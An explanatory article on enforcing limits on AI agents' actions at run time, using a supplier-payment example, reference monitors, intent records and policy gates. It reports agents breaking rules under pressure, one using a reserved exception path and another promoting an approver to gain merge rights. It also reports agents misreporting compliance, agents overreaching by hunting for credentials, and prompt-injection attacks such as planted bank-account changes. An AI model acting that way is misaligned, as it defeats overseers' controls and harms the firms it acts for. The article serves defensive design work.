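# Run-time enforcement of limits on AI agents' actions, and the staged granting of autonomy

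## How an AI agent's decision becomes an action, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and software carries them out. Agents now pay invoices, delete files and change live computer systems, often with nobody watching each step. Run-time enforcement means checking an agent's actions while it works, using software outside the model that can refuse them. In staged deployment, an organisation first lets an agent only advise, later lets it act within enforced limits, and widens its authority as evidence about its behaviour accumulates. Much of the thinking behind both comes from computer security, where engineers have tried since at least the early 1970s to contain programs they had no reason to trust.

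Suppose an assistant pays a firm's suppliers. Company policy, the standing rules that apply regardless of who asks, allows at most €2,000 per payment and €5,000 per supplier per day. A user approves the payment of invoice 4471, for €1,840, to one supplier's registered account by Friday. The policy and the approval are separate limits. The policy would allow a €1,900 payment to another supplier, but the user has not approved it.

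### The agent loop

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot make a payment itself. Ordinary software around it, called a harness, carries out the actions it requests. The harness also assembles the text the model reads: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, a description of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. To pay invoice 4471, the model might first look up the invoice by producing a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation with stated parameters. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and produces a second tool call, this time for a payment, with an amount, an account number and a date. The harness sends that request to the payment service with credentials the service accepts, and the service transfers the money. The harness then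 adds the confirmation to the text, and the cycle continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

A user's request becomes more specific as the agent turns it into an action. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that the user's words become a goal, then a plan, then tool calls, then one concrete operation, which may differ materially from what the user asked for. For example, "Pay invoice 4471" contains no account number, so the model has to supply one, perhaps from the supplier register or perhaps from an email it read two steps earlier.

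But the payment is only text until the harness passes the call on. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) bases its whole design on this gap between output and action, and says that software should treat a model's outputs as proposals and never as commands.

### Why instructions in the prompt do not bind the model

The easiest way to limit the assistant's actions is to write the limits into the system prompt, where they become part of the model's input. They make some outputs less likely, but nothing in the harness blocks a payment of €2,400. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

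How often models break written rules depends heavily on the model and on where the rule appears. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on office tasks in simulated organisations. In each of its 97 scenarios, the agent could not finish the job without breaking a rule. The user stated the rule in the request in one version, while in another it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. The researchers ran both versions with and without persistence, where the harness told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work up to six times when it stopped early. With persistence, agents broke the user's rule in 8.5% of runs and the document's rule in 43.6%. Without it, the figures were 4.7% and 32.2%.

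Agents almost never broke the rule because they didn't know it. In 98.3% of the document violations under persistence, the rule had appeared in the text before the agent first used a work tool. A second model examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting.

One of their runs comes close to the supplier example. A research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. The agent, Google's Gemma 4 12B, tried to sign under the name of an authorised signer, and the signing tool rejected the attempt. The agent stopped. After the harness's second reminder it released the money through an exception path that the written procedure reserved for re-sending payments a bank had returned, a restriction it had just noted in its own reasoning. The check on signatures was code, and it held. The restriction on the exception path existed only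 as a sentence in a document. (When the user stated the same rule in the request, the same model did not pay, even after six reminders.)

These figures come from a stress test, so 43.6% is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary work. In every scenario with a rule, the rule conflicted with the goal. The researchers used a single harness and tested no proprietary models. Results also varied widely between models: under persistence, the most compliant, GLM 5.3, broke the document rule in 1.0% of runs, and the least compliant, gpt-oss-120b, broke it in 89.7%. A firm also cannot rely on asking the agent afterwards whether it complied, because in 12 of 20 violations that the second model examined, Gemma 4 26B reported that it had.

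Firmer wording helps, up to a point. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested explicit compliance mandates in the system prompt against nine tactics employees might use to press an agent to bend a rule. The mandates improved every model's compliance, though the size of the improvement varied by an order of magnitude, and blunt claims of authority often triggered a refusal anyway. Appeals to urgency still worked on eight of the twelve models. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a less visible failure, in which a model does simple arithmetic itself instead of calling the calculator tool that its prompt makes mandatory. Skipping the calculator may do no harm, but if the model skips a mandatory look-up in the supplier register, the firm loses a safeguard and the output may look no different.

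Prompts are still useful. Baracaldo recommends keeping the rules in the prompt as guidance, so that the agent plans sensibly, and objects only to mistaking that guidance for enforcement. The effect can be large. According to *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), the investigation of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI found that, in tests, agents can be over a hundred times less prone to break into infrastructure when they run with their production harness and system prompt. But this makes violations rarer without ruling them out, so a firm that wants no payment above €2,000 also needs something that stops the remaining cases.

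### Four sources of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, sorts dangerous actions by cause.

An agent overreaches (the post calls this "overeager behavior") when it understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The payment assistant would overreach if it noticed two more overdue invoices from the same supplier and paid those too. The action looks like good problem-solving, and there is no hostile reasoning to detect.

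An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will affect. It might confuse a shared resource with a test copy, or pay a supplier whose name is close to the right one. Anthropic's log includes a similar case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest-matching name, though that job might have belonged to someone else.

An AI agent's model reads invoices, web pages and emails in the same stream of text as its instructions, so a third party can plant an instruction or a false claim in a document (say, that the supplier's bank details have changed) and the model may act on it. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites a success rate of roughly 24% for such attacks on agents built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and nearly double that when the attacker reinforced the injected text. Training models to rank instructions by their source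 has reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

The remaining source is a model that pursues a goal neither the user nor an attacker gave it. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. The post predates the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's production systems. People may reasonably disagree about whether that was extreme overreach or something worse.

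Anthropic concludes that the practical defence in all four cases is to block the action. This is correct, and it spares the defender from diagnosing a motive, but the same limit does not stop all four. A €2,000 cap stops a €20,000 payment whatever its cause, but it lets through a €1,840 payment to a fraudster's account. Catching the second payment requires comparing the account number in the tool call with the one the user approved.

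### The execution boundary and the gate

That comparison belongs at the execution boundary, which Wu and colleagues define as the last point at which a system can deny a proposed action before it has an outside effect. *Subjects, Not Authors* places this boundary between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened", and calls it the only place where enforcement is possible. That is slightly too strong, because a firm can also withhold the payment tool or try to recall a transfer afterwards. However, withholding the tool also gives up its benefit, and many effects cannot be undone.

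For invoice 4471, the boundary lies between the harness and the payment service. A gate there receives each tool call, with its amount, account and date, and lets it through, refuses it, or escalates it to a person. A refusal need not end the task. In Claude Code, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user. Claude Code uses a language model to decide on anything beyond a list of routine operations, so those decisions can be wrong.

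Security engineers usually divide the gate's work between two components. NIST, the US standards institute, calls them the policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable policies, and the policy enforcement point, which carries out the resulting decision. In the usual sequence, as Baracaldo describes it, the enforcement point intercepts a request and queries the decision point, which fetches the relevant rules from a separate store, evaluates them and returns a grant or a denial. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the request. This arrangement lets the finance department lower the cap from €2,000 to €1,500 without anyone editing the payment software. It also adds a connection that can fail. If the decision point does not answer, the enforcement point has to refuse the request (known as failing closed), because otherwise an outage would switch the limits off. Sharma and Shah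 prescribe the same behaviour when the audit log is unavailable.

The model is part of neither component. It may propose a payment or, in Wu and colleagues' scheme, even a change to the policy, but it never makes the final decision on either.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such a gate comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which set out what the US Air Force would need for people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious but authorised user who could write and run any program. Because keeping outsiders away would not stop such a user, the defence had to control the running program and limit it to the data and programs that an outside authority had allowed for its user. An AI agent fits this description well because it works on a user's behalf with legitimate access, and nobody can list in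 advance what it will attempt.

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of permitted kinds of reference. The monitor had to meet three requirements.

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
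- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the program can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

The teams that the government hired to break into its own systems had succeeded every time, but even a failed attack would have left a system's security unknown. Anderson therefore insisted that the mechanism be small. Similarly, when an agent passes a benchmark without a violation, we still don't know whether it will stay within its limits elsewhere.

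GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not fully meet the requirements for a reference monitor. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program called on the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could be counted as the monitor instead, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises had also already succeeded against it.

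Agents fail in similar ways. If the payment assistant also has a command line and a browser session logged in to the bank, a gate on the payment tool covers only one of three paths. Complete mediation, the property that every path to an effect passes through the gate, therefore depends on the particular installation, and Wu and colleagues say that their specification cannot provide it. Agents can also tamper with the gate. In one run by Lee and colleagues, an agent that needed a code owner's approval to merge a change used an emergency option to make the reviewer who had already approved it an interim code owner. The size requirement is hardest to meet when the gate is itself a language model, because no one can test a large model's behaviour exhaustively. Sharma and Shah therefore exclude all such models from the trusted core of their design and admit only components that give the same answer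 for the same inputs.

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy its owner gives it. It does not check whether the policy is good or whether a requested payment is the one the user intended.

### Four levels of authority

How much the firm relies on the gate depends on how much authority it gives the agent. At the advisory stage, the agent can only propose actions, so the assistant drafts the payment for invoice 4471 and a clerk enters it at the bank. At the approval stage, the agent takes each consequential action only after a person approves it, so the assistant sends the €1,840 once the user has confirmed it. At the bounded stage, the agent acts alone within limits enforced from outside the model. The assistant pays this invoice and others without asking, up to €2,000 per payment and €5,000 per supplier per day. In unbounded execution, the agent takes consequential actions with no such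 outside limit. The assistant holds the bank credentials, and the €2,000 rule exists only in its prompt.

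## Turning a request into a checkable record of what was approved

A gate can check that a payment is going to the approved account only if someone has recorded that account. "Pay the supplier's invoice by Friday" contains no invoice number, amount or account. The firm therefore needs an intent object, a structured record of what a person approved, with fields that software can test. In the running example, it might specify one payment of €1,840, for invoice 4471, to the supplier's account ending 0193, no later than Friday. Without such a record, the firm could find the payment on its bank statement and still not know whether the agent had kept to the approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task while exceeding the authority the user delegated.

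### Who writes the record

The simplest way to create the record is with a form. The user picks invoice 4471 from a list, and the form copies the amount from the accounts system and the account number from the supplier register. This avoids having to interpret a written request, but someone has to build a form for each kind of task. Users could also write the record themselves, though few will want to fill in machine-readable limits for every task. The most flexible option is for a model to draft the record from the user's written request and for the user to confirm it.

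A drafting model adds a step that can go wrong. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, separate the expressed intent (the words the user typed) from the inferred intent (the software's reading of them) and the authorised intent (the part of that reading that the standing policy allows). They asked three openly available models to extract limits from 55 test requests. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but correctly limited which resources it could access in only 18% to 58%. A model is thus more likely to identify a payment request correctly than to work out exactly what the payment may cover. A confirmation screen should show the account and the amount, because a summary such as "Pay supplier" hides the fields most likely to be wrong.

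Some systems avoid interpreting the request. In *KAIJU* (2026), "intent" is a number set by whatever triggered the agent: 0 for a routine scheduler, which may only observe, 1 for a human operator, and 2 for an explicit override. The model cannot raise the number, but the number is the same whichever invoice an operator mentions. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes a finer-grained version, in which developers write policies in advance for the intents they expect users to have, with a fallback for requests that fit none of them. These policies can treat paying an invoice differently from viewing one, but they cannot limit the agent to invoice 4471 unless something extracts that number from the request.

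### Why the record comes before the reading

Suppose the agent opens the supplier's email before anyone finalizes the record. A fraudster has added a line claiming that the supplier has changed banks and now uses an account ending in 7742. The model drafts the record with that number, so the payment later matches the record and the gate allows it, even though the fraudster chose the account.

Zhu and Wang therefore derive their record, which they call an intent certificate, only from the authenticated user's message and trusted data about it. The agent may use attachments, web pages, tool results, long-term memory and even the model's own earlier answers when planning, but these cannot add to the certificate. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an instruction to export all records. The certificate covers reading and summarising, so the gate blocks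 the export even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

This rule can be applied to invoices, even though the amount comes from a document that an outsider wrote. The user can authorize the amount by looking at the invoice and approving €1,840, and the form can take the account number from a register the firm controls.

Sometimes the target of an action is unknown when the user makes the request. For example, a user may ask an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. Zhu and Wang's system issues two certificates for this request. The first allows only reading and summarising. The system issues the second, which allows deletion, after the user has picked a record. The agent can read untrusted material in between but cannot use it to gain permission.

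### Session intent in "Bounded Agents"

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives one of the more detailed specifications of such a record. Whoever starts a session declares its intent in advance, and the agent can neither infer it later nor change it. The specification has up to five fields:

- **Objective:** a line of text, such as "Pay invoice 4471 by Friday". It helps a human reviewer, but software cannot reliably compare an action with prose.
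- **Permitted resources:** patterns with wildcards, such as `invoices/4471` or `suppliers/*`, which the gate matches against the action's target.
- **Permitted actions:** types of action, such as reading or paying.
- **Prohibitions:** resources that stay off limits whatever else the record permits.
- **Action-resource map (optional):** the resources that each type of action may touch.

A record that permits reading and writing, and separately permits access to the invoice and the supplier register, also lets the agent write to the register and change the supplier's bank details. The firm can prevent this by using the optional map to allow the agent only to read the register. For any action in the map, that action's entry replaces the general patterns.

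The gate checks prohibitions first, and they override every permission. If a firm permits `suppliers/*` and prohibits `suppliers/bank-details`, the gate blocks actions on the bank details even though they match both patterns.

In strict mode, the gate refuses any action outside the declared intent. In warn mode it allows the action with extra logging, and in audit mode it allows the action with a flag. Only strict mode is enforcement, because a fraudulent payment would still leave the account in the other two. Muruaga suggests starting in warn or audit mode while the firm learns to write good specifications, which is sensible as long as nobody counts that period as protection. If a session has no intent specification, the gate applies only its other conditions, including the agent's general permissions. Zhu and Wang's gateway is stricter, and refuses the action or requests clarification when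 a certificate is missing.

### Narrowing without widening

The intent may restrict what the agent's permissions already allow, but it may not add to them. Let *R*<sub>S</sub> and *A*<sub>S</sub> be the resources and action types in the agent's permissions, and *R*<sub>Ψ</sub> and *A*<sub>Ψ</sub> those in the session intent. When the session is created, the system checks that

*R*<sub>Ψ</sub> ⊆ *R*<sub>S</sub> and *A*<sub>Ψ</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>S</sub>.

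Any action that fits the intent has its target in *R*<sub>Ψ</sub> and its type in *A*<sub>Ψ</sub>, so it is also within the permissions. For example, if the assistant has no access to payroll, a user's request cannot give it that access.

Muruaga's design has an exception, however. The firm can also ban pairs of action types within one session, such as reading confidential files and sending external messages, but the ban on a pair lapses if the declared intent explicitly authorises both types. The proof covers resources and action types, but "never widens" is false of the banned pairs. The damage is limited because the exceptions are settled before the session starts and no model output can add one.

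The narrowing rule keeps a misread request within the firm's policy, but it does not ensure that the agent stays within the request. A record that allowed any payment up to €2,000 to any account would satisfy the rule and let the fraudster's payment through. Zhu and Wang state that their gateway cannot exceed the standing policy even if the component that reads requests is compromised, but that it confines the agent to the request only if the certificate accurately represents the request.

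Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. In each of 609 combinations of task and attack, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the test did not depend on whether a model would follow the planted instructions. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that made unwanted changes fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. He credits these reductions to the intent check. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. Twelve of those created calendar events and two altered a scheduled bank transaction.

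Those two resemble the case of invoice 4471. Muruaga's design leaves out checks on individual parameters, so a payment to 7742 has the same type as a payment to 0193. The gate could tell them apart only if the firm treated each payee account as a separate resource. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks that did harm directly also got through because each was a single action within the agent's permissions.

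Enforcing all six of the gate's conditions also lowered the task completion rate of an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person granting approvals. These drops are for the whole system, and the intent check accounts for an unknown share of them.

### Permitted refinement

The record has to specify the payment's parameters to stop the changed account. It also has to leave some parameters open, because a person who asks for payment by Friday has usually not chosen the day or the wording of the bank reference. Wu and colleagues use an intent object that contains immutable constraints and states the dimensions along which the agent may refine the request. The gate then checks the finished action against both. The table applies this approach to invoice 4471.

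| Field | Intent object | Valid refinement | Changed payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Frozen: 4471 | 4471 | 4471 |
| Amount | Frozen: €1,840 | €1,840 | €1,840 |
| Payee account | Frozen: ending 0193 | ending 0193 | **ending 7742** |
| Payment date | Agent chooses, up to Friday | Thursday | Thursday |
| Bank reference | Agent writes, must include 4471 | "Invoice 4471" | "Invoice 4471" |
| Result | | Matches | Refused |

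The gate checks that the agent's value for a frozen field equals the approved value, and that its value for an open field lies in the permitted range. It should also refuse any field that the record does not list. Otherwise, the agent could add "repeat monthly" to a payment that matches the record in every other way.

The kind of limit matters as well as its value. In Zhu and Wang's example, the request is to create an entry "with amount 23.50", and the certificate allows any amount up to 23.50 plus a small tolerance. This blocks an entry of 2350 if the agent drops the decimal point. But an upper limit on the invoice payment would let the agent pay the supplier only €184 and leave the rest unpaid, so that amount needs an exact match.

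The record can likewise identify the account by description or by number. If it refers to "the supplier's registered account", it will follow any change to the register, including one a fraudster makes before Friday. Freezing the number 0193 prevents this, but requires a new approval when a supplier really does change banks. For payments, the extra approval seems worth the trouble.

None of this works unless the gate examines the finished action. Wu and colleagues require the action to be fully materialised, meaning that every parameter that affects execution is already filled in. If the tool call names only the supplier and the payment service looks up the account afterwards, the gate has no account number to compare. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a first version of its system that verified only a fingerprint of the intent text, so an attacker could obtain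 approval, swap the action and have the new one executed. The fix was to check the exact bytes about to run.

A firm can write the refinement rules before any request exists. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* by Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), staff authorise a sequence of instruction templates in advance. The system releases one template at a time and allows a tool call only if its arguments satisfy that template's constraints. This suits a monthly payment run, where the steps are known and only the details vary, but not an agent that must choose its own tools as it goes, which the designers exclude.

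### Extracting a plan from the request

When nobody can write the limits in advance, a system can derive them from the user's request. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this by turning the request into a program. A "privileged" model receives only the user's words and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes the steps in Python: find the invoice, read the amount, look up the supplier's account, pay. An interpreter outside the model runs those steps. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads untrusted documents and returns values to the program. The privileged model never receives those values while planning.

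An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a second payment, because the program has no line for one. It can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs, and it can corrupt a value. If the program takes the account number from the invoice, the fraudster's number goes into a legitimate payment step. To guard against this, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and applies policies at the tool call, such as a rule that payee accounts must come from the register. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds that even the restricted Python CaMeL uses has features that make it hard to prove how information flows through a plan.

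*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several cooperating agents. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper. They ran five models on 949 attacked tasks each and switched the value policies off, so their results measure the fixed plan alone. Average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that difference comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show it is immune to stronger attacks.

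Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL violated the rule that intent must be fixed before data is read. One agent copied text from a website or database into its instruction to another agent, whose planner treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. In a demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent passed on a line planted in the applicant database along with the summary, which led the messaging agent to also email the data to an outside address. When Peters-Gill and colleagues passed such text through a separate channel that the planner could not read, no attacks succeeded.

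Committing to a plan early makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. If the look-up revealed that someone had already paid half of invoice 4471, an ordinary agent could investigate, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if the planner had foreseen that possibility.

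### Certifying the limits of a request

Zhu and Wang's certificate lets an agent choose its steps but limits their effects. It is tied to one user and session, and contains a fingerprint of the request, the permitted and denied kinds of action, limits on resources and effects, a confidence score and an expiry time. It also sets the most permissive outcome allowed, such as a draft or immediate execution, though the underlying gateway may handle the action more cautiously. The gateway first hides every tool the request does not justify, then checks each proposed call against the limits. In a small scripted test, hiding tools without checking calls still let 2 of 7 unsafe cases execute, because an agent could enter an excessive amount in a tool it legitimately needed.

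In the main experiment, the same three openly available models produced both the certificates and the actions. Each model ran 34 synthetic tasks three times, giving 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request and 108 harmless ones. The gateway accepted 40 unsafe actions as drafts for later review and executed none. Of those 40, 24 exceeded the requested amount, and their certificates' limits were missing or too weak to stop them.

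The zero is less impressive than it looks. The system also completed none of the 108 harmless tasks without review. It produced a draft in 36 of them, and in 67 the model made a malformed call. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, the underlying gateway executed no unsafe actions even with the certificates switched off, because it already turned risky changes into drafts. The certificates did reduce what the agent could see and propose, but the trial does not show that they prevented harm the older controls would have allowed.

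Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded runs with stricter rules for reading the limits. Unsafe drafts fell from 20.2% to zero in the attack and ambiguous trials, but useful results on harmless tasks also fell, from 33.3% to 13.9%. They devised the stricter rules after seeing the failures, so the improvement may be smaller on new requests. For now, the main obstacle is getting a model to write down an exact amount and target, a weakness that also appeared in the 55 extraction tests.

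### The record and what the person meant

The record can be wrong from the start, even if attackers can't reach it. Suppose the user meant invoice 4417, the model wrote 4471, and the user confirmed the draft without noticing. When the agent pays €1,840 to the right supplier's account on Thursday, every field matches the record, so the gate allows the payment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows only that an action is consistent with the intent object, not that the object represents what the person intended. Zhu and Wang could measure this difference in their trials because they had written the correct limits for each synthetic request themselves, but a firm has no such reference for live requests.

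*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that gives the same decision whenever the action, policy and recorded state are the same. Fatmi excludes the correctness of intent from the gate's scope, arguing that enforcing it would destroy three guarantees: that decisions are deterministic, that nobody can bypass the gate, and that an auditor can replay a decision later.

A gate cannot always determine whether a confirmed record matches what the user meant. Two users can type the same sentence and confirm the same record while meaning different invoices. A deterministic gate receives identical inputs and must give both users the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. A more capable model at the gate would not help, because only the user knows which invoice they meant. The user could supply that missing input, so "undecidable" is the wrong term for intent correctness at the boundary. In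 computer science, an undecidable question is one that no algorithm can answer in every case, even with the whole input.

Fatmi's three guarantees do not rule out asking for a judgement about what the user meant. Faramesh can already defer an action until a person approves it. That person's judgement is not deterministic, but once recorded it becomes a fixed input, so an auditor who replays the case gets the same decision. The judgement about the user's meaning could be recorded and used in the same way. It would not affect whether an agent can bypass the gate, which depends on what other routes to action the agent has. Excluding such judgements is therefore right for a gate that works only from the record, but too strict for the system as a whole.

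The gap is easiest to close before the record becomes fixed. Zhu and Wang's gateway asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous or the model's confidence is low. A screen showing "Invoice 4471, €1,840, account ending 0193, by Friday" gives a user who meant 4417 a chance to notice the error. It helps less with a condition the user never thought to mention, such as that payment should wait until the goods arrive. The record has no field for delivery, so on Thursday the gate will allow the payment whether or not the goods have come.

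## The deterministic check before an action runs

When the agent produces a tool call to pay €1,840 for invoice 4471, a deterministic check can compare the call with the record of what the user approved and with the firm's standing policy. The check runs in ordinary code, without asking a model for a judgement.

### From tool call to decision

The gate first intercepts the call before it reaches any software that can make a payment. It then rewrites the call in canonical form, one fixed way of writing an action, because models write the same payment in many ways. The amount might appear as "1840", "1,840.00" or "1.840", and some software would read the last as less than two euros. A canonical form might require the amount in cents, the account number without spaces and the fields in a set order. The rules then have to handle only one version, and identical actions have identical hashes (short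 fingerprints computed from the text).

Fatmi illustrates this with three requests to send the same email. The second lists the fields in a different order, and the third adds an empty field and a space at the end of the message. Faramesh reduces all three to the same canonical text and hash. But a trailing space that is harmless in an email could change a password, and dropping it there would give two different actions the same hash. The payment software also has to execute the canonical version, or details that the gate discarded could still take effect.

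In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) describe a similar choice for coding agents. They write π(*y*) for the properties of a result *y* that later steps depend on, and treat two results as equivalent when π(*y*) = π(*y*′). For a code change, π(*y*) might include the tested behaviour, new dependencies and modified files, but not the exact text of the patch.

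The gate next gathers the state that the policy refers to. For the limit of €5,000 per supplier per day, it needs the total already paid today, and it has to get that figure from the accounts system because the model could misreport it. Faramesh then applies a decision function to the action *A*, the policy version *P* and the state *S*:

(*A*, *P*, *S*) → *d*,

where *d* permits the action, denies it or defers it to a person. According to Mandl and colleagues, the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a software security foundation, also lets a gate modify an action. That could be useful for removing a confidential attachment from an email. For payments it seems unwise, since cutting €2,400 to €2,000 creates a payment that nobody asked for.

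The gate records its decision before anything runs. A Faramesh record contains the hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the state, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous record. Anyone who alters an old record breaks the chain of hashes after it. An auditor can also rerun the decision. In Fatmi's example, the same inputs lead to the same deferral, while a stricter policy or a changed state leads to a denial. If the gate permits the action, it issues a permission tied to the action's hash, and the software that carries out actions rejects any request without one.

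Any of these steps can fail, for example if the accounts system does not respond or the amount is unreadable. The gate then fails closed by refusing or deferring the action, as Faramesh did in all 200 of Fatmi's tests with timeouts or an emergency stop. As a result, an outage in the accounts system on Friday afternoon would also hold up every legitimate payment due that day.

### What determinism guarantees

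The check is deterministic even though the agent may not be. Mandl and colleagues note that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt, even under settings meant to prevent this, because of numerical effects and the way servers batch requests. The assistant may propose payment on Wednesday in one run and on Thursday in another, but the gate always returns the same decision for a given proposal if the policy and state are unchanged.

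Sharma and Shah set four conditions for a deterministic boundary. The same inputs must lead to the same authorisation decision, the software must validate parameters deterministically, the audit log must be complete and reveal tampering, and an approved action must always have the same effect. A payment service that looks up the account only after the gate approves the action breaks the last condition.

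A deterministic check can still enforce a wrong rule. If someone enters a payment limit of €20,000 instead of €2,000, the gate will reliably allow payments up to ten times the intended limit. However, the firm can find such an error by testing and fix it once, which is much harder with a model that follows a rule only most of the time.

A deterministic rule can also depend on an unreliable input. For instance, a rule might block an agent from sending any document that a classifier labels confidential. The gate always treats the label the same way, but the classifier may mislabel the document.

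### Writing the €2,000 limit as a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small language for writing rules like this. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must all hold) and an enforcement (what happens then). One of their examples asks the user to confirm a bank transfer if the recipient is not a family member. The firm's cap could take the same form:

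```
rule @limit_payment
trigger Pay
check amount_exceeds_eur(2000)
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger fires when the agent proposes a payment, before the payment happens. The firm would have to write `amount_exceeds_eur`, which is a short function. It works only if it reads the amount correctly, which is why the canonical form matters.

The enforcement determines what kind of limit this is. `stop` ends the agent's run. `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed, so the firm would no longer have a fixed cap, because a user could approve €2,400. `invoke_action` runs a predefined action instead. `llm_self_examine` tells the model about the violation and asks it for another action, which lets the task continue but relies on the model's judgement again.

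AgentSpec intervenes only where a rule applies. If the assistant later gains a second tool called `Refund` that can also send money, this rule won't cover it, and the assistant can use the tool freely until someone writes a rule for it.

### Permissions that change during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from refusal instead. A Progent policy lists the tool calls an agent may make, and the gate blocks any call that matches no rule. For invoice 4471, the policy could be:

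```
allow read_invoice when id == 4471
allow pay when amount <= 2000 and account == "...0193"
```

A policy can also contain `forbid` rules, which take precedence over `allow` rules. Each rule specifies a fallback for blocked calls: end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

Nobody has time to write such a policy for every task, so in Progent a language model drafts it from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside material. It is harder to handle tasks that need permissions nobody could foresee. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent learns that it has to post a message on Slack only after reading the email, which could also contain an attacker's instruction.

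Progent therefore lets a model propose changes to the policy and uses ordinary software to classify them. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, tests this for each tool. In effect it searches for a call that *P*′ would allow and *P* would not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the change automatically. If one does, the change needs approval.

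Suppose the policy first allows payments to any registered supplier. After looking up the invoice, the model proposes narrowing this to the account ending in 0193. If a planted line then leads the model to propose 7742 instead, the solver finds a newly permitted payment and classifies the change as an expansion, even though the policy still permits only one account. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

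The guarantee doesn't cover the initial policy or the person who approves expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's security depends heavily on correct and complete policies, and that instructions planted in tool results may cause an update to relax them. The solver flags such a change, but someone still has to reject it.

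### Company rules over local rules

A firm will usually have several policies at once. The company caps payments at €2,000, and the user's approval limits this task to one account. The safest way to combine policies is to allow an action only if every one of them allows it. With company policy *C*, department policy *D* and task policy *T*, the permitted actions are then

*A*(*C*) ∩ *A*(*D*) ∩ *A*(*T*).

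Adding a policy can only shrink the set of allowed actions, so a department can lower the cap to €1,000 but cannot raise it to €3,000.

Progent instead consults the company policy first and follows any rule there that applies. It consults the local policy only if no company rule applies. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the company policy alone, but their published algorithm doesn't ensure this. The table applies the algorithm to a local rule that allows payments to the account ending in 0193.

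| Proposed payment | Every policy must allow it | Progent, with company rule "allow up to €2,000" | Progent, with company rule "forbid above €2,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,840 to 0193 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| €1,840 to 7742 | Refused | **Allowed** | Refused |
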